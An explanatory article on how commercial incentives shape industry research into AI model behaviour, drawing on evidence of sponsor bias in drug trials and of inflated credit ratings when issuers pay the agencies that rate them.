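# Commercial incentives in industry research on AI behaviour, and how to weigh its findings

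## What AI behaviour research is, who produces it and how they earn money

AI behaviour research is the study of what AI models do when people use or test them. Most of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers ask how often a model invents facts, whether it flatters its users, when it deceives them and which requests it refuses. They can't find the answers by reading the model's code, because a language model learns its behaviour from training on very large amounts of text, not from rules its developers write line by line. Researchers therefore have to run the model many times and count how often each behaviour occurs.

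A behavioural finding is a published claim about what an AI model does. Suppose a company announces that its chatbot makes up a source in 4% of answers. To get that number, its staff wrote or borrowed a set of questions, ran the chatbot on them and scored the answers, either by hand or with a second AI model (a model grader). If other people use the same questions and scoring rule to compare models, the set is a benchmark. Harder questions might have raised the figure to 15%, and a narrower definition of "made up" might have lowered it to 2%. These choices are made by the producer of the finding, the organisation that carries out and publishes the study, and many producers gain or lose money depending on the result.

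### Where findings appear, and who checks them first

The fullest account of a new model is usually its system card, a report on the model's tests, abilities and risks that the lab publishes with it. Labs are the companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The lab's staff decide what goes into the card. Outside testers sometimes contribute results, but no editor or referee has to approve the document. The same is true of company blog posts, which are often shorter and leave out more of the method.

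A preprint is a research paper that its authors post online before peer review, or instead of it. Moderators at arXiv, the main server for AI preprints, check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but not whether its results are right. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) counted 44,832 preprints in the server's AI category in 2025, up from 12,520 in 2021, and formal publication can lag by months or years. Many preprints go on to a conference, where two or more specialists read the paper but seldom rerun the experiments. Some of the most important preprints never reach a conference. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, point out that Meta released its report on the LLaMA model only as a preprint, and OpenAI put its GPT-4 report on its own website.

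Leaderboards rank models by benchmark score or by users' votes. The only review they get is what the operator's rules require. Arena, the best-known leaderboard, will score a model before its public launch if the developer confirms in writing that the tested version is the one it intends to release. Arena removes the model if it is not public within two weeks of the score.

White papers are reports that companies review internally and publish in their own name, often for customers. Many surveys are published the same way. Survey respondents, such as heads of IT security, report what they have seen AI systems do, so surveys measure the systems' behaviour only indirectly. University surveys are more likely to pass review by an ethics board and, later, a journal.

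### The producers and their income

Labs sell subscriptions and paid access to their models, and they raise money from investors who expect those sales to grow. A lab that publishes a finding about its own model is therefore describing a product it sells. OpenAI produced 19 of the notable models of 2025, more than any other organisation, according to *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

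Startups that sell testing or security earn money from organisations worried about what AI might do. HiddenLayer, for instance, sells software that protects AI models from attack and publishes research on how such attacks work. Consultancies such as McKinsey sell advice on adopting AI, and McKinsey also runs a widely quoted annual survey on the subject.

Leaderboards used to be academic side projects. Arena began as one at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, and now sells detailed evaluations to labs and other companies. According to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), this service reached $100 million in annualised revenue within eight months of launch, though customers pay by use, so the income may not recur. The labs that buy evaluations also quote Arena's rankings when they launch models. When the company, then called LMArena, began selling evaluations,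 it promised to evaluate every model by the same method, with no preferential treatment.

Nonprofit evaluators rely mainly on donations. METR, which measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, takes no money from AI companies but uses large amounts of free model access from them. Nonprofits can also do commercial work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, charges its partners at least what industry consultants would charge, puts any profit into its public research and promises to disclose sponsorship.

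Universities get money from tuition, public grants and gifts, and some of the gifts come from the companies they study. For example, Business Data Solutions' notes on the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026) list Google and OpenAI among the AI Index's supporting partners, along with the US National Science Foundation. Such ties are not always disclosed. In social media research, where the same question arose earlier, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that half of the papers in top journals had disclosable ties to industry through past funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those papers did not mention them.

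Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, spend taxpayers' money and have nothing to sell. But they answer to governments that may want AI companies to invest in their country, and they rely largely on the labs' cooperation to test models before release.

### Conflict of interest, bias and fraud

Someone has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain from one answer to a question they are judging. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, stress that a person can have a conflict without acting on it. Bias is a systematic lean in the results. It can arise in good faith and with no money at stake, as when an academic hopes for a striking paper. Someone commits fraud when they fabricate data or conceal what they know in order to deceive.

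In the earlier example of the chatbot that makes up a source in 4% of answers, the company had a conflict of interest before testing began, because a low number helps sales. If its staff honestly tested the topics they knew best, and the chatbot happens to do well on those, then 4% is a biased estimate of how it does in general. If they deleted bad answers to lower the number, they committed fraud. An outsider can often spot the conflict in a minute by looking up who employs the authors. Finding the bias requires studying the method or comparing other tests, and showing fraud usually requires the raw records. A conflict of interest is therefore a reason to look harder at the number, but it is not yet evidence that the number is wrong.

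It also helps to know whose model is being tested. A first-party evaluation is a test of a model by the company that made it, and a third-party evaluation is a test by anyone else, including competitors. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 248 evaluation sources that appeared after the models' release. In 20 of them, a developer reported results for its own models alongside results for other developers' models, and the researchers classed the latter as third-party. This fits the definition, but a lab that tests a rival's product has a stake in the result. Other third parties may depend on the model's maker for access or money.

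### How much of the research comes from industry

Bosten and Kleinberg cover the longest period. They downloaded papers from 2000 to 2024 from the main archive of language-processing research and kept 58,687 of them. To identify industry papers, they searched the authors' affiliations for company names and abbreviations such as "GmbH" and "Corp." They found that 27.65% of the papers had at least one author from a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, peaked at 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. Only 2.68% of the papers were written entirely by company authors, so around nine in ten industry papers also had an author from outside industry.

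Bosten and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, even that of a Google employee who writes about Finnish grammar and has little to gain from the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a narrower rule, marking a reference with an asterisk only if a for-profit AI company published it or more than half of its authors work for one. A paper with one company author out of five gets no asterisk, but Bosten and Kleinberg would count it. They also note that the conferences in their archive, unlike most journals, do not require authors to state their conflicts.

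The figure is similar for preprints. Maganur and Kejriwal identified the authors' affiliations for 28,370 AI preprints from 2025, and 35% of these had at least one author from industry. They could not identify affiliations for another 16,462, but they checked 50 of those by hand and found that 62% were purely academic. If that small sample is typical, the overall share is about 36%.

Industry's share of papers is much lower when measured by funding than by authorship. Gnewuch and Ruas searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences for corporate funders. The industry-funded share rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in the data. They treat these figures as a lower bound because authors sometimes fail to name a funder. The figures may also be low because a company's own employees, whose funding is their salary, may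 not acknowledge a funder, and their papers would then count as unfunded. The industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for those with no recorded funding. This gap is weak evidence about quality, because citations measure attention, and some of that attention goes to software and datasets that companies give away.

Stanford HAI attributes only 11.5% of all AI publications in 2024, including journal articles, to industry and 68.1% to academia. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) analysed 56,800 papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 and found that the share with an industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell.

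All these studies count AI or language-processing papers in general, without separating out behavioural findings. They also largely miss the system cards, blog posts and white papers that companies tend to publish alone. Industry's share of what the public reads about model behaviour is probably higher than a third, but none of these studies measured it.

Reuel and colleagues come closest, for one part of the subject. They examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, looking for evaluations of seven kinds of social impact, including bias, harmful content, privacy and environmental cost. They scored each for how much it disclosed, from 0 (no evaluation) through 1 (a vague mention) and 2 (a result with little method) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test). Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, and third-party reporting averaged 2.64.

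This gap is in how detailed the evaluations are, and a detailed evaluation can still be unsound. The comparison also favours third-party papers, because the team searched for ones that evaluated each impact and kept only those that were peer-reviewed, but included developers' release reports whether or not they discussed the impact. Profit cannot be the whole explanation, because release reports from companies and from nonprofit developers both averaged 0.56, while those from government developers averaged 0.36. Still, commercial motives came up in the team's ten interviews with developers. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." The team disclosed that some of its members had worked on models or evaluations in the study.

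### Why industry research is still worth reading

Ignoring all company-funded research would mean discarding more than a third of recent language-processing papers, most of them with university co-authors, and much of the only evidence on some questions. Labs can test a model months before anyone else can use it, and they hold the records of what millions of people ask their models and what the models answer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that the companies that regulation might affect generate and control the data scientists need to study the technology, and are also a major source of the field's funding.

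Computing power is just as unevenly spread. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models in 2025, of which companies produced 87 and universities produced one. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. Outsiders can test such a model through its public interface, but they cannot retrain it to find out where a behaviour comes from. There was already a funding gap in 2021, when the US government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence and Google spent the same amount on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

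Industry papers as a class are documented about as well as academic ones. Coakley and colleagues checked whether papers shared their code and data and described details such as hardware and experimental set-up. In 378 comparisons by item, conference and year, industry papers did better in 200 and academic papers in 177, a difference that chance could explain. Companies choose which work to submit to a conference, so the results are weak evidence about the work they keep back. But they suggest that the thin reporting in many release documents is partly related to the kind of document, and that readers should ask for the method behind a claim wherever it appears.

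### The order of the checks

Drug trials and credit ratings come first, because researchers in medicine and finance have measured what paying for a result does to it. The checks on a claim about AI then run in this order:

1. Work out which result would benefit the producer.
2. Look for what the producer did not study, release or report.
3. Examine the scenario, the comparison and the scoring.
4. Trace any figure from a consultancy or security vendor back to its source.
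5. If an outside evaluator did the work, judge how independent it is.
6. Compare answers from parties whose interests differ.
7. Decide how much the claim should change your mind.

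## What drug trials show about sponsor bias

Drug companies pay for most of the trials that test their products. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a new drug, an older drug or a placebo (a dummy pill) and compare how the groups do. If the trial is also double-blind, neither the patients nor the staff who assess them know who is taking what. Published reports usually state who paid, and trials of the same illness tend to measure the same outcomes, so researchers can compare results by funder. Any difference is called the sponsorship effect. Researchers have published hundreds of these comparisons since the mid-1990s, according to Sismondo's *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021).

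### How often results favour the sponsor

The broadest summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international organisation that evaluates medical evidence. It combined 75 papers, each of which had compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Results on efficacy (how well a treatment works) favoured the sponsor's product more often in the company-funded studies, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding favoured a product, this ratio would mean that about 64 of every 100 company-funded studies did.

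The ratio was slightly higher for overall conclusions, at 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). In the six papers that also compared studies' conclusions with their results, the two agreed about 17% less often when a company had funded the study. Some of the bias therefore seems to enter when authors describe what they found, and readers can avoid that part by reading the results themselves.

For harms, the ratio was 1.37, but it came from four papers and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so company-funded studies might report side effects more favourably, less favourably or about the same. Cochrane rated its evidence as moderate quality for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

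Sismondo, who co-authored an earlier version of the review, argues that the only possible conclusion from these figures is that company funding biases trials. But companies may instead be funding drugs that work, in which case their trials would come out well even if everyone involved were scrupulous. Ratios that pool trials of different drugs can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### What standard quality checks leave out

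Medical reviewers have a standard checklist for judging whether a trial is likely to mislead. They ask whether the researchers assigned patients by a truly random sequence, hid upcoming assignments from the staff who enrolled patients, kept everyone blind to the treatment, followed patients to the end and reported all the outcomes they measured. Cochrane found no difference between company-funded and other studies on four of these points. Company-funded studies did better on blinding, where they were 1.25 times as likely to have a low risk of bias.

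These questions concern how well researchers ran the trial they chose. A company can do well on all of them and still test its drug against a weak competitor, give that competitor at a poor dose or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, looked for sponsor bias in trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. They replaced the drug names in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials with "Drug A" and "Drug B", and two physicians who did not know the sponsors rated which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians judged that 27 of the 30 favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer funded them.

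The rating scale had no neutral point, so the 27 include trials in which the physicians saw the drugs as about equal, with a minor advantage for the sponsor's. But if neither drug had a systematic advantage, some of the small leads should have gone to the competitor's drug. Peer review does not seem to have helped much, since 19 of the 21 peer-reviewed abstracts also favoured the sponsor.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports for choices that could have tilted the result. Several concerned dose. By the mid-1990s, studies had suggested that risperidone works best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses cause more movement-related side effects without working better. Some later trials still allowed up to 12 mg. Trials involving olanzapine often capped it at 15 mg, which ruled out its most effective dose of 20 mg. In two trials, the drugs would have counted as equivalent if the sponsor's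 drug achieved just over 60% of the competitor's effect. One abstract gave the significance level for a side effect on which the sponsor's drug did well but not for those on which it did badly.

The researchers stressed that most of these choices were subtle, that they had no proof the choices changed the outcomes, and that they saw no attempt to mislead. They also found that company trials were often better run than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group.

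Some of the drugs did work better than others. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found olanzapine more effective than risperidone, and risperidone more effective than quetiapine. Two of the three results in the title of Heres and colleagues' paper match this pooled evidence, so a result that favours its sponsor can still be true.

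It also matters which company paid for a trial. Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007), in *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with another drug. In each trial they designated one drug as the test drug, usually the newer statin. They found no clear difference between company-funded trials and the rest in how often the results favoured the test drug. But among the 95 company-funded trials, the odds of a favourable result were about 20 times higher if the test drug's own manufacturer had paid. The confidence interval runs from 4 to 93, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Biases in favour of competing drugs can cancel out in an average, so a reader who checks only whether a company paid would miss the effect.

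### The same drugs under different funders

To rule out the possibility that companies simply fund better drugs, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same drugs but differed in who had a stake in the result. This was possible because different companies, universities and governments often test the same pair of drugs.

One of these pairs is the antidepressants Effexor and Prozac. Wyeth introduced Effexor in 1993 and over about the next 15 years funded trials against Prozac, which Eli Lilly made. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of the three with other funding. The example illustrates the method well, but three trials are so few that even if funding made no difference, a split at least this favourable to Wyeth would occur about one time in eight.

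The calculation has two steps, which are easiest to see with paroxetine, another antidepressant:

1. Find the drug's lead in each group of trials. When the manufacturer was involved, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded, against 31% on placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. Without the manufacturer, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on placebo, a lead of 2 points.
2. Subtract one lead from the other. The sponsorship effect for paroxetine against placebo is 14 points.

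Measuring a drug by its lead over placebo rather than its raw response rate removes differences that affect both groups in a trial, such as how ill the patients were at the start.

Oostrom then applied the same logic to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, adjusting for publication year and rating scale. A drug counted as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial, employed an author, supplied the data on its website, or appeared in the authors' acknowledgements or declared conflicts of interest. Oostrom measured efficacy in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely results are spread, so that results from different scales could be compared. On average, a drug beat the placebo, or the weakest drug in its trial, by 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsorship added 0.17, about half that average. It also raised a drug's chance of being the best in its trial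 by 28 percentage points, when the average chance was 39%.

Oostrom confirmed that companies fund more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors. Neither practice can explain the 0.17 effect, because it comes from comparing the same drugs in the same pairings. Timing explains a little of the effect, which falls to 0.14 after adjusting for the years since approval. Companies tend to test their drugs early, when a lucky run of results may have helped a drug win approval. Giving more weight to larger trials reduces the effect to 0.10. For antipsychotics alone it was 0.09, which could be due to chance, so most of the support comes from antidepressants.

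Oostrom estimated that measurable design features, including the choices of dose and patients that Heres and colleagues suspected, explained 4% of the average effect, though the margin of error ran from below zero to 45%. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same pair of drugs were similar in length, size, dose and how ill the patients were. Features that the reports did not record, such as how closely staff monitored patients, could also have contributed.

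An earlier analysis of largely the same antidepressant trials seems to point the other way. In *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, Cipriani, Furukawa and colleagues (2018), whose collection of trials Oostrom used, found no substantial difference in response rates by industry funding. They cautioned that few of their 522 trials had independent funding and that many did not disclose their funding. Two differences between the analyses probably explain much of the disagreement. First, Oostrom also compared trials funded by rival companies with one another and found an effect of 0.25 standard deviations, against 0.16 between company-funded and independent trials. Second, Cipriani and colleagues included as many unpublished results as they could find, while Oostrom's main estimate uses only published trials. If companies influence the evidence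 mostly by choosing what to publish, including the unpublished trials should shrink the effect.

### Unpublished trials

Oostrom tested this with 77 unpublished trials whose results were available from regulators, registries and the companies. When a sponsored drug's result was one standard deviation better, its chance of publication was 15 percentage points higher. For drugs without a sponsor, the difference was 3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Publication bias, in which some results are more likely to be released than others, was therefore concentrated among drugs whose sponsors had money at stake.

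How much of the 0.17 publication bias explains depends on how many trials are missing. Adding the 77 known unpublished trials to the sample cut the effect by 20%, but there are probably many more. Oostrom's sample contained results for only 23%, or roughly one in four, of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If each known unpublished trial represents four like it, the effect falls by about 50%. If every trial in the sample, published or not, is one of four, and all the missing ones resemble the known unpublished trials, the effect falls by about 90%. Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise. The last scenario supports the claim that publication bias explains most of the effect, but it depends on a guess about the missing trials.

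A company that wants the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a drug must report the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials of that drug, including the failures. The FDA also sees the plans before the trials begin, so the company can't later hide a trial from the agency or swap the main outcome for a better-looking one. In 2008, Erick Turner and co-authors used the FDA's files to check what had reached the journals for 12 antidepressants. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues did the same for four newer ones in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022).

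| | 12 older drugs (approved 1987–2002) | 4 newer drugs (approved 2008–2013) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in the FDA's files | 74 | 30 |
| Trials without a clear benefit that journals reported as such | 4 of 37 | 7 of 15 |
| Average effect in the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Average effect in the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Nearly all the successful trials in both groups reached the journals as successes. Among the older drugs, selective reporting made the average effect look about a third larger than it was. (Turner and colleagues measured effects against the spread between individual patients, and Oostrom against the spread between groups of patients in different trials, so their figures can't be compared directly.)

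The FDA reviewed seven trials of vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, all run by its maker. The two that succeeded appeared in journals, but none of the five that failed did. A doctor who read both published trials and found no fault in either would have thought the drug nearly twice as effective as all seven trials showed (an effect size of 0.28 against 0.16).

Companies can also publish a failed trial in a way that hides the failure. Two trials of desvenlafaxine found no clear benefit by the method the researchers had planned. A single paper pooled the trials using a different method of handling patients who dropped out, and the pooled result was statistically significant. The separate, non-significant results began on the fifth page of the results section.

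Turner and colleagues' comparison includes no independent trials, so it measures selective reporting by companies, not the full sponsorship effect. The inflation for the newer drugs disappeared when the researchers included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, though those are the doses that had done well in the trials.

### Preregistration

Preregistration means publicly recording a study's plan and outcome measures before the results are known. It lets outsiders count the trials that began and check whether the published outcome is the planned one, though it doesn't force anyone to publish. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors began requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish it in a member journal. A 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials and required companies and other sponsors to post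 results.

The sponsorship effect in Oostrom's data was 0.22 standard deviations for trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 for later ones. It was close to zero among registered trials, but these made up only 12% of the sample, so this comparison is less certain. Turner and colleagues found a change in the same direction, with the share of unsuccessful trials that journals reported as unsuccessful rising from 11% to 47%.

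Both papers leave the cause uncertain. Companies might have become more open without the new rules, because lawsuits and critical research had drawn attention to hidden antidepressant trials in the same years, and attitudes to transparency were changing.

The rules also have large gaps. Turner and colleagues note that US authorities had left uncollected more than $5 billion in potential fines for unreported results, and that many journals still published trials registered late or not at all. They favour a stronger version, Registered Reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and makes a preliminary decision to publish before the study begins. More than 300 journals offered this by late 2021, but few major medical journals did.

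### How companies manage trials and papers

Sismondo argues that in "industry-funded" drug research, companies usually do more than pay university researchers to run a study. Between 70% and 75% of what drug companies spend on trials goes to contract research organisations, businesses that run trials for a fee. Company statisticians usually analyse the data. Specialists called publication planners decide which papers to produce, hire writers to draft them and guide them through the journals. The academics named on a paper may have little chance to change it. Sismondo calls this ghost-management.

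On this account, the company makes many of the decisions itself and can make them with sales in mind, so outside researchers' conflicts of interest are only part of the problem. It can split one successful trial into several papers, or use its own marketing staff and paid speakers to tell doctors about it. Occasionally there is outright misconduct. Documents from a lawsuit over citalopram, an antidepressant, showed that employees of Forest Laboratories had published conclusions about its use in children that the trial data could not support.

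Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues (2023) examined 600 trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Of these, 68% had some company funding and 59% had an author who worked for a company, but fewer than 5% had a company employee as first author. Company analysts took part in the analysis of 47% of the trials. They did all of it in 21% of the trials, and in 37% of those funded entirely by companies. Sismondo's description therefore fits many influential trials, but outside analysts are more common than it suggests. The published record can't show how much freedom those outside analysts had, or who drafted the text.

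Of the trials with company funding, 89% favoured the sponsor's treatment. These were the most cited trials, and successful treatments attract citations, so that figure doesn't measure bias. The figures on openness are more useful. Trials funded only by companies published their full plans more often than the others did (92% against 72%), but only one of these 303 trials had made its patient data available, compared with 15 of the other 297. A company can therefore publish its full plan and still withhold the patient data an outsider would need to redo the analysis.

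### Should funding itself count against a study?

If company funding predicts favourable results and the usual checklist doesn't detect why, reviewers could add funding to the checklist. Lisa Bero, who worked on both the Cochrane review and the statin study, argued for this in 2013. She said that funding fits the definition of a bias because it shifts results systematically in one direction, and that researchers have measured this effect. Sismondo later drew the same conclusion from the Cochrane figures.

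The statistician Jonathan Sterne took the other side in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* (2013). He asked whether reviewers should classify company-funded studies as being at high risk of bias, given that highly skilled and experienced professionals tend to run them. A blanket rule would mark down even a careful company trial without identifying anything wrong with it. The alternative is to look for specific faults that money might cause, such as a poor comparison or a missing outcome, and mark a study down for those. Bero objected that this approach assumes reviewers can identify every such fault and measure it perfectly.

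The later evidence suggests that much of the bias lies in the collection of trials that reaches the public, rather than in the individual trials. Both published vilazodone trials may have been excellent, in which case a reviewer would have been wrong to mark either as flawed. But a reviewer who accepted the published average because neither trial had flaws would still have misjudged the drug. Sterne's position is therefore stronger for judging how well a particular trial was run, while Bero's is stronger for deciding what to believe when some trials may be missing.

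A funding item would also need to record which product the funder sells. Simply comparing industry-funded statin trials with all the others would not have revealed sponsor bias.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

AI companies resemble drug companies in the ways that matter most for bias. A lab that tests its own model chooses the questions, the competing models and the settings for each, much as a drug company chooses a competitor's dose. It also decides whether to release the result. Many findings about AI behaviour also depend on judgement. Psychiatrists score depression by observing a patient, which Oostrom notes leaves more leeway than a laboratory test, and someone who scores chatbot answers for flattery has similar leeway.

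But drug research has safeguards that most AI behaviour research lacks. Turner and colleagues could measure selective reporting only because the FDA held the complete set of trials. No regulator routinely receives the results of every test that a lab runs on a model. Drug trials are normally registered, but AI researchers seldom register a study of model behaviour before running it. Drug trials also have agreed ways to measure outcomes. About 85% of the antidepressant data in Oostrom's sample used the same depression scale, and success usually meant that the score fell by at least half. Companies that report how often their chatbots invent facts can use different tests and definitions. AI companies therefore have more freedom than drug companies now have to choose which results to report and how to present them, although this doesn't show how much they use that freedom.

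The incentives are also less clear in AI research. A drug company almost always gains if its drug looks effective, but an alarming finding about AI can help one producer and hurt another, so there may be no single direction of bias to correct for. For both reasons, Oostrom's 0.17 is evidence that a funder's stake can matter a great deal, but it is not a correction to apply to claims about AI.

Outsiders can often repeat a test of AI behaviour, which is a large advantage over drug research. The average late-stage drug trial costs $35 million, and a typical antidepressant trial follows a couple of hundred patients for about eight weeks. Anyone with access to a public chatbot can ask it several hundred questions in an afternoon, often for a few dollars. If the company has published its questions and scoring rule, a critic or competitor can check its claim within days.

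Prozac is the same molecule in every trial, but a company can update a chatbot without changing its name, or withdraw it, so outsiders may be unable to repeat a test on the same system. They also can't retest a model that the lab has not released, or check a claim based on private records of users' conversations. Low testing costs also make it easier for a company to get a flattering result. A company that hides a failed drug trial writes off millions of dollars, and there are still patients and doctors who know about the trial, and usually a registry entry. A lab can run a benchmark under twenty different settings in a day and publish only the best score, without disclosing the other nineteen.

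## What credit ratings show about raters paid by those they rate

A drug company that funds a trial is testing its own product. When a company borrows money by selling bonds, an outside agency judges how risky the bonds are, but the borrower, known as the issuer, usually pays the agency. Economists call this arrangement issuer-pays and have measured its effects in several ways.

A credit rating is an agency's assessment of how likely a borrower is to repay and how much investors would recover if it didn't. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, all American agencies, dominate the business. The scale runs from AAA, for extremely safe debt, down to D, for debt in default. Bonds rated BBB or higher count as investment grade, and many pension funds and insurers may not hold anything lower. A better rating therefore makes borrowing cheaper. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*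 (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) points out that investors want accurate ratings but issuers want favourable ones.

### Why agencies began charging issuers

From 1909 until about 1970, agencies mostly sold their ratings to investors. Subscribers could pass ratings on to people who had not paid, and the agencies abandoned this model just as cheap photocopying spread. Bush (2022), in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, gives a second reason for the change. Under the old model, agencies worked from the same public information as everyone else, and their ratings did no better than other measures of risk. An issuer that hires an agency can show it confidential information. Once issuers were paying, agencies could also publish their ratings free.

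In 2008, S&P charged up to 0.0425% of the value of most corporate bond issues to rate them, with a minimum of $67,500. A company that borrowed $500 million might pay about $212,500, and an agency whose rating disappointed the company could lose its future business.

### How rating shopping inflates honest ratings

Rating shopping means seeking several assessments and using only the most favourable. It can inflate published ratings even if every agency is honest.

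Suppose a bond has a 4% chance of default. Three agencies estimate that chance independently, and each is equally likely to arrive at 2%, 4% or 6%, so each is right on average. The issuer asks all three in private and publishes the lowest estimate. It publishes 2% unless all three agencies say 4% or more, which has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8 in 27. The issuer therefore publishes 2% in 19 cases out of 27, 4% in seven and 6% in one. The published estimate averages 2.7%, which understates the risk of default by about a third.

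The table extends the example to fewer agencies and to a bond that is harder to judge, for which each agency is equally likely to say 1%, 4% or 7%.

| Agencies consulted | Average published estimate, easier bond | Average published estimate, harder bond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 2.0% |

The bias grows with the number of agencies and with how much they disagree. The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp reached the same conclusion in a formal model, in which more complex assets led to more shopping and more biased ratings. An investor who saw all three estimates could average them, and one who knew only that the issuer had consulted three agencies could still make a rough correction. But issuers can keep the rejected estimates private.

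Issuers of ordinary US corporate bonds have difficulty shopping for favourable ratings, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all of these bonds whether or not the issuer pays. Shopping is easier for issuers of securities built from pools of loans, who can prevent a rating by withholding the information an agency would need.

### Evidence from corporate bonds

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P continued to charge investors until July 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares their ratings of bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change, because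 the study compared S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds.

After S&P began charging issuers instead of investors, its ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this reduced the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The comparison doesn't show which ratings were more accurate, and S&P may have been too harsh when investors were paying. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. If it had been correcting harsh ratings in general, it would probably have raised the ratings of other bonds too.

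Becker and Milbourn studied what happened when Fitch became a serious competitor to the two larger agencies, Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch gained more, the two larger agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one calculation, companies below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

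They favour the explanation that an agency protects its reputation for the sake of future profits, which competition reduces. They found that companies' accounts predicted default as well in the industries where Fitch had expanded as elsewhere, which is evidence against the alternative that Fitch had simply expanded where default was harder to predict. But a later analysis, which controlled differently for unobserved differences between industries, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. The evidence on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a fourth agency, DBRS, did.

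### Evidence from mortgage securities

The worst failures involved mortgages. Banks put thousands of home loans into a pool and sold claims on the repayments in layers called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first and the top tranche last, so the top tranche can be much safer than the average loan in the pool. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) does the same with bonds or other debts. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), many CDOs before the 2008 crisis pooled the riskier tranches of mortgage securities, which were hard to sell on their own.

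To decide how much of each CDO deserved an AAA rating, an agency used a statistical model of how many debts might default together, and its analysts could then adjust the result. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compares the model's results with the actual ratings for 916 CDOs, using data from one leading agency. The paper's 2009 draft reports that 84% of the adjustments increased the AAA share, and that the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points. The increases were largest where the model's AAA share was lowest. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, analysts added 26.8 points to the model's 42.6%, while in the top fifth they added almost nothing.

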